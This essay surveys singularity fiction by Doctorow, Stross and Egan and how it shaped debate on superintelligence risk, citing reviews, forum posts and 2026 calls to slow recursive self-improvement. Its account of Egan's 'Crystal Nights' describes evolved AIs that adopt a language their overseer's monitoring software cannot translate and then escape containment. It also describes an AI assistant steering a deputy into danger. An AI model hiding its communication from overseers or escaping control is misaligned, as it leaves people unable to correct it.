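Doctorow brought Vinge's idea closer to MacLeod's joke. *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* (Doctorow, 2007) contrasts two views of history. In one, the world has been getting worse since a lost paradise, and this decline naturally ends in apocalypse. In the other, the world is progressing, but progress must also stop somewhere, if only because people run out of improvements to imagine. Doctorow calls this upper limit the singularity, or the "progressive apocalypse", and he was still using that phrase in 2012 as the title of an interview with the Singularity Weblog.

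Doctorow describes Vinge's singularity as the stage at which people can upload their minds, speed them up and copy them. That isn't Vinge's definition, and uploading isn't one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. A reader, David Harmon, objected that the description seemed very specific and fitted Doctorow's argument suspiciously well. Uploading is the part that most resembles going to heaven, because the mind leaves the body and lives for ever, whereas a machine cleverer than everybody doesn't look much like the Rapture.

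Doctorow has never simply mocked the singularity. In his article on Kurzweil he wrote that he still didn't know whether it was a spiritual or a technological belief system, though it had "all the trappings of spirituality". As he described it, if you live right and your society is just, you will see the day when your flesh falls away and your consciousness ascends. He had already written *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), whose characters survive death by restoring themselves from backups.

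The scholarly article *There and Back Again* treats that novel and *Accelerando* as books that encourage belief in immortality through uploading by making it seem normal. Stross did complain in *Three arguments against the singularity* that some readers took him for a believer. But it is harder to show that readers got this hope from the novels than to find it in them.

### Huw's jury service

*The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) began as a fragment Stross couldn't use, not as a satire on believers. He said in Newcomb's discussion that he had roughly a thousand words about a man who wakes in a bathtub after a wild posthuman party. He emailed them to Doctorow, whom he had not yet met. They sent the file back and forth, each rewriting the other's latest passage before adding more, until they had a novella, "Jury Service". An editor at SciFi.com bought it, and they wrote a sequel, "Appeals Court",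 for the magazine *Argosy*, which published the two together as a chapbook and then closed. Later the publisher Tom Doherty wanted a book, so they wrote a second half.

Doctorow and Stross's *Rapture of the Nerds* follows Huw Jones, a Welsh potter who hates technology. He wakes in a bathtub with a biohazard sign tattooed on his forehead, in a room that wasn't a bathroom when he went to sleep. It is the end of the twenty-first century, and about a billion people remain on Earth. The rest, including Huw's parents, have joined the "cloud", a Matrioshka brain like the one in *Accelerando*. Its minds sometimes send Earth plans for inventions that could destroy industries and belief systems. To protect Earth, people picked at random for Tech Jury Service decide which inventions to release.

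Huw's jury sits in Libya, where he catches a virus that turns him into a device for an alien ambassador, partly because speaking Welsh has given his mouth the right exercise. He is then taken to America, part of which is now the Sovereign Christian States, and finally into the cloud. There he must testify before a galactic tribunal that is considering whether to eliminate the humans who still have bodies. In *The Cassini Division*, by contrast, humans decide whether posthumans should live.

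Stross said the novel was "to some extent an argument" with *Accelerando*, and that he was testing to destruction ideas he had treated less critically there. But he called himself "a skeptic, not a hater", and thought it would be "kind of cool" if everyone uploaded tomorrow. Doctorow said the book showed "measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt". Parts of the singularity story excited him as much as its keenest promoters, and he was laughing partly at how solemn he was himself. He wanted someone to rewrite "The Preacher and the Slave", Joe Hill's union song about preachers who promise hungry workers pie in the sky when they die. The writer R. U. Sirius suggested "There'll be pie in the sky when you don't die" as a start.

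Sirius had expected the novel to be more savage. Stross replied that it is hard to attack today's dreamers in a setting where their dreams have already come true, and that by the time he and Doctorow thought of doing so, they were stuck with what they had written. MacLeod had the same difficulty. Novelists who write about life after the singularity must assume it happened, so they can mock the believers' motives, but it is harder to mock their forecast.

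Pawel Frelik, reviewing the novel for the Los Angeles Review of Books, found it very funny but thought it had "little else to offer". He compared it to the *Transformers* films for the way it bombards its audience, and said the constant absurdity made even the potentially serious ideas hard to accept. He was sure the thin plot and characters were intentional, and suggested that a world in which Huw can adjust his moods with sliders may leave no room for emotional depth. Stross's account of how the book began suggests a simpler explanation, that two writers were amusing each other by email. He said there was room for a serious novel criticising transhumanism, but that "it wouldn't look much like Nerds".

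## What the books told readers about the danger of superintelligence

Humanity dies out in *Accelerando*, but some readers took it for a hopeful book. In May 2026 Stross, posting as cstross on the technology forum Hacker News, told people never to let anyone call it techno-optimistic or pro-AI. By the end, he wrote, "our entire species is extinct" and survives only as simulations or memories in something "arguably not alive". Most of the evidence that readers missed this comes from Stross himself, and people who email an author about uploading aren't a representative sample. But it's an easy mistake to make, because humanity disappears in the background while the Macxes, or copies of them, go on having adventures.

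In *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, posted on LessWrong in 2025, Raymond Arnold used Stross's novel as a worked example of a slow takeoff that no single power wins. People who expect such a takeoff imagine many powers keeping one another in check, defensive technology keeping up with weapons, and something like a normal economy continuing. Arnold thinks this is unlikely. He also thinks the people who expect it mostly picture the early years, when humans can still follow what is going on. He wanted somebody to describe the later years, and found that Stross more or less had.

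Defences work remarkably well in the novel. When India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war, American and European satellites stop most of the missiles. A million outbreaks of "gray goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control, threaten to overheat the biosphere, but a planetary immune system that grew out of the World Health Organization contains them all. Arnold said the story was more optimistic than seemed realistic to him, perhaps because of passages like these. He added that it was about as optimistic as such a world could plausibly be, unless somebody builds a friendly AI powerful enough to put permanent safeguards in place.

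Arnold and Stross can both be right about the book. In it, people lose their place because they can't compete in Economics 2.0. No weapon wipes out humanity, and a missile shield can't protect people from a more efficient market. Anyone who hopes that a balance of power will keep people safe needs to explain how people will stay strong enough to be part of it.

Arnold was careful about how much to conclude from a novel. Stross wasn't trying to bring about a political outcome, which removes one source of bias, but his need for a story that humans could follow was another.

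### Stross's three arguments

Stross wrote "Three arguments against the singularity" in June 2011 to correct readers who thought he believed in it. He summarized his case as "Santa Claus doesn't exist" (in the text reprinted by CodeProject). He admitted that he couldn't prove any of the three ideas he disputed impossible, and guessed at how likely they were.

Stross first argued that people were unlikely to build human-level AI, a necessary step towards Vinge's superintelligence. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies, and evolution kept it because it helped primates survive. Much of it is useless to a machine or its owner. People want computers that can take a hint, but not ones that are lazy or moody or have plans of their own. Stross did not want his self-driving car to argue with him about where to go. He also expected ethical obstacles. Switching off a conscious program might be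 murder, and using genetic algorithms to evolve software towards consciousness might be genocide, so society might restrict such research as it restricts research on human embryos.

Stross took his alternative from the novelist Karl Schroeder and had used it in his novel *Rule 34*. Engineers could build an AI whose sense of self is attached to the person it serves, so that it perceives that person's needs as its own. It would be no more likely to make itself cleverer than your right hand is to "grow a motorcycle". Stross therefore expected "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", and neither a hard nor a slow takeoff.

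Stross thought uploading might be possible, but that it would refute the doctrine of the immortal soul and start a holy war. He also thought that minds that evolved in bodies would do badly without them, and quoted Moravec, who compared an uploaded human among native AIs to someone in a diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. Last, he objected to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation run by an advanced civilisation. He said that nobody inside could test this, and he doubted that anyone capable of running such a simulation would bother with ancestors as primitive as us.

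The economist Robin Hanson (2011), in *Stross on Singularity*, called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". Hanson had just published his own doubts about runaway self-improvement, and Stross had linked to them. But Hanson objected that most thoughtful believers in the singularity would accept much of what Stross said. They already agree that AI built by hand would be helpful and that unmodified uploads would eventually lose out. They disagree about when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve and whether the growth will happen in one place, and Stross had addressed none of these questions.

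Hanson pointed out that if we have a vast number of descendants, many people could be simulated even if only a small fraction of those descendants run simulations. If there were a quadrillion descendants and one in a thousand simulated a single ancestor, there would be a trillion simulated people, compared with roughly a hundred billion who have ever been born.

A commenter called Simon made a simpler objection under the essay. He said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-interested AI tomorrow "and damn the consequences". This is more damaging than anything in Hanson's reply, because Stross's case depends on what people will want, and a few who want something else are enough to undermine it. Another commenter noted that Stross had discussed only AI built on a human template, and not whether other kinds could improve themselves.

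A week later, Stross followed up with an essay on the Russian Cosmists that made the case he would repeat in his 2018 talk. Readers in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* were unimpressed, and one pointed out that Pythagoras was a vegetarian but geometers don't have to be.

### The serving hand goes to work on AI

Stross was partly right about what people would want. Companies have built helpful machines that don't need sleep and weren't designed to be lazy. But companies also use these machines to build AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and its AI agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic adds that no system can yet design and develop its own successor unaided, and that reaching that point is not inevitable. In *Inside the Race to Make AI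 Build Itself*, Booth (2026) reported that people in the industry fear progress will soon accelerate violently.

Stross seems to have assumed that a machine would improve itself only if it wanted to. Its owners could set it to improve itself even if it had no such desire.

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), saying that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds the next. As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic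 is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) said this offer was so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

Stross ruled out both a hard takeoff and a slow one. A hard takeoff hasn't happened, but his forecast against a slow one looks bad now that the head of a leading AI company is asking for limits on how fast AI is developed.

In 2011 Stross had also said that people would be at risk of disaster only if they harboured "self-destructive impulses". By 2017 he seems to have seen such impulses in a startup that used machine learning to get people addicted to apps. Stross generally thinks banning technologies is a bad idea, but in a reaction preserved by the programmer Simon Willison, he wanted every country to make this one a crime.

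### Breeding minds in a crystal

*Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008) appeared three years before Stross asked whether evolving conscious software would be genocide. It follows Daniel Cliff, a billionaire who uses his processor to evolve a conscious AI. The processor is a crystal that computes with light, and it is far faster than any other.

Julie Dehghani, the researcher Cliff most wants to hire, turns him down. She says that evolution works by failure and death, and that nobody has the right to inflict that on purpose. Cliff replies that if he doesn't do it, someone with worse intentions will. She asks how his project would stop theirs. He answers that it's a race and whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable. She isn't persuaded, so he hires somebody else.

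Vinge had used the same reasoning to argue that bans would fail, and it is still used today. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he also proposes export controls and talks with China, whereas Cliff's only plan is to win the race.

Cliff's creatures, the Phites, look like crabs and live in a simulated world called Sapphire. He erases ten million of them in an instant to make room for the descendants of a few thousand promising ones. He arranges famines to make them inventive, and hundreds of millions of tribes starve. He tells himself that their suffering is shallow. After they learn to talk, he finds "Grief" in an alphabetical list of their topics of conversation, as the only entry under G.

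Cliff decides that night to make the Phites immortal. But each crystal costs half a billion dollars and he has no room for more Phites, so he also takes away their ability to have children. When some of them compose laments for the old life, software called the Thought Police keeps the laments from spreading. Cliff isn't a sadist and has a reason for everything he does, usually haste or money.

He loses control in stages. The Phites find a way to improve their own brains, and the improved ones adopt a language his software can't translate. He freezes their world for six months while linguists try and fail to translate the language. With competitors catching up, he restarts Sapphire and nudges some Phites into staying unimproved, so that the others have to explain things to them in the old language. He also recruits an informer called Primo, who tells him he was ill-prepared for the task he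 set himself.

Eventually Cliff gives the Phites laboratory equipment in the real world and refuses to slow them down while they use it. Within a day they go from simple chemistry to physics beyond anything humans know. The Thought Police would have stopped them from escaping through the data link, so the Phites create a small universe and pull the crystals into it with them. Cliff, who is on his way down in the lift, survives with burns to 60 per cent of his body.

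Egan's story shows in detail how Vinge's guards might fail to hold a much faster mind. It also fits Egan's view that no kind of intelligence is higher than the human kind, since Cliff's assistant guesses that the Phites were only forty or fifty years ahead of human physicists. But this isn't very reassuring, because minds no deeper than ours escaped a well-funded team in a day through their speed and their owner's haste.

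Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), a page on the story's nomination for the British Science Fiction Association's award, quotes a reviewer who compared it to *Frankenstein* and wrote that "we can't help but cheer" for the computer beings, the Phites. That reviewer was worried about the creator, not his creation. Egan encourages this reading, because the Phites only want to leave and the one person we know they hurt is the man who starved them. Everyone else was lucky, since beings with so much power and such a good reason for resentment could have done far worse.

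### Egan and the worriers

Egan has mostly made fun of people who fear that AI will escape its makers, although *Crystal Nights* might lead readers to expect him to sympathise with them.

In *Zendegi* (2010), Nate Caplan offers half a million dollars to be the first person to upload, mentions that his IQ is 160 and recommends his blog, Overpowering Falsehood. The post *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* identifies the blog as a stand-in for Overcoming Bias, which Hanson and Yudkowsky started. The novel also has a Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, whose AI is supposed to design a better AI, and so on until "a being of truly God-like powers" emerges within weeks or even hours. A billionaire who hopes to become immortal gives the Project his fortune. He dies disappointed, and five billion dollars goes on "padded salaries and empty verbiage". The Project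 is modelled on Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which wanted to make sure that a superintelligence would be friendly. Egan's joke is close to MacLeod's, and it mocks hope more than fear.

Yudkowsky is also one of Egan's greatest admirers, according to the post. He called *Permutation City* "simply the best science-fiction book ever written". A reviewer quoted in the post found the satire feeble because Egan was too nice to be nasty and not a good enough mimic to mock.

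Egan was nastier in "Death and the Gorgon", which *Asimov's* published in early 2024. Beth, a small-town sheriff in Colorado, investigates a cave-in that has destroyed a vault of frozen heads. Her investigation leads to Optimized Giving, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's distant future. It runs a lottery that offers dying people free freezing, and the winners carry out contract killings in return. Egan is attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and especially the part of it that worries about the far future. The story ends with Beth's contempt for "the fools who believe that they're going to be omnipotent", where "they" refers to computers.

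The AI that does harm in this story is a police assistant called Sherlock, which tells Beth's deputy what to say while he works undercover as a follower of the charity. When the deputy is handed what he believes is a deadly virus and told to inject it, Sherlock predicts that the man he is impersonating would go ahead, so he does. The deputy thinks of Sherlock as a friend, but it only predicts what a character would do and takes no account of what will happen to the deputy.

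Some of the people Egan was mocking agree that the movement deserves satire, but they complain that he dismisses its ideas without arguing against them. That is true of the story, though a detective story isn't the best place for the argument.

In a blog discussion of Yudkowsky's work, Egan, or someone posting under his name, accused Yudkowsky and Bostrom of contriving probabilities for "immensely unlikely scenarios", then adjusting them until their own projects came out ahead of everything else. Suppose the future could hold 10¹⁶ people. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all is then worth ten million lives on paper, which no ordinary charity can match. If the chance is really one in a billion billion, it is worth a hundredth of a life. Nobody can measure the difference between such small probabilities, so the result depends on which one a person chooses.

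This is a good objection to any case that rests on tiny probabilities, but not to the view that the danger is large. A risk of 1 per cent a year, for example, adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. Egan would say that such figures are invented too, and that both sides are appealing to intuition. But his own intuition, that AI can't be more than a faster version of us, doesn't make the risk small, since that description also fits the Phites.

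### Who was listening?

The books did well within science fiction. *Accelerando* won the Locus Award for best science-fiction novel in 2006. Stross recalls that "Lobsters" made the shortlists for the Hugo and the Nebula, two of the field's leading prizes, but won neither. Editors put *Crystal Nights* in two best-of-the-year anthologies, and it has appeared in five other languages. Doctorow gives *The Rapture of the Nerds* away on his website, though its free availability doesn't show that many people read it.

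Stross never claimed a mass audience. In the 2012 discussion on the WELL, he told Newcomb that he and Doctorow shared readers with Vinge, Neal Stephenson and the rest of a "smallish group" of writers. He said their main readers were internet geeks who preferred stories in which "things get smarter" to traditional ones in which things go faster. The wider public seems to get its picture of dangerous AI from the screen. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, discusses mostly films, including *2001*, *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina*, and notes that journalists still refer to *The Terminator* when they write about AI. He credits Isaac Asimov with the greatest influence in print.

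The audience was small, but it included some influential people. Yudkowsky said that *Diaspora* "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity". This is the best evidence that any of these novels influenced someone who went on to shape the debate about AI, though it doesn't show that Egan taught him to see AI as a danger. Hanson had long enjoyed Stross's novels, but they don't appear to have changed his mind about anything. Arnold took a scenario from *Accelerando*, but he already had his own views on whether it was likely. No comparable testimony has turned up for MacLeod's argument about striking first, or for Doctorow.

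The heads of the technology companies have a different favourite, Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels describe a society without money or work, run by mostly benevolent superintelligences. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects their praise for him. Elon Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg have recommended Banks, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning the future after human-level AI. The article opens with a survey of reading tastes that also mentions Heinlein, Asimov, Stephenson and Tolkien. Stross appears in the article only as a critic, and it offers no evidence that his fiction, or that of MacLeod, Doctorow or Egan, influenced these men.

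In 2023, Stross complained that rich technologists had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". He said that authors are entertainers, not futurists, and invent horrors because horrors make good settings. He was talking about other people's books. The executives' enthusiasm for Banks doesn't fit his complaint very well either, since Banks wrote a utopia. Boucher and McAvan think the executives still misread it, because Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich. They see the novels as a ready-made way for executives to justify what they are doing, but don't claim that the novels made anyone build anything.

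Liking Iain M. Banks's novels doesn't seem to determine what a reader thinks about the danger of superintelligence. Dario Amodei has cited *The Player of Games* to argue that humane values tend to win, but he also asks for limits on how fast AI is developed.

Stross told Hacker News that where things were heading was already obvious in the late 1990s, when he wrote "Lobsters". That is his explanation for why *Accelerando* may now look like a plan that somebody followed, with software doing the work of companies and AI helping to build AI.
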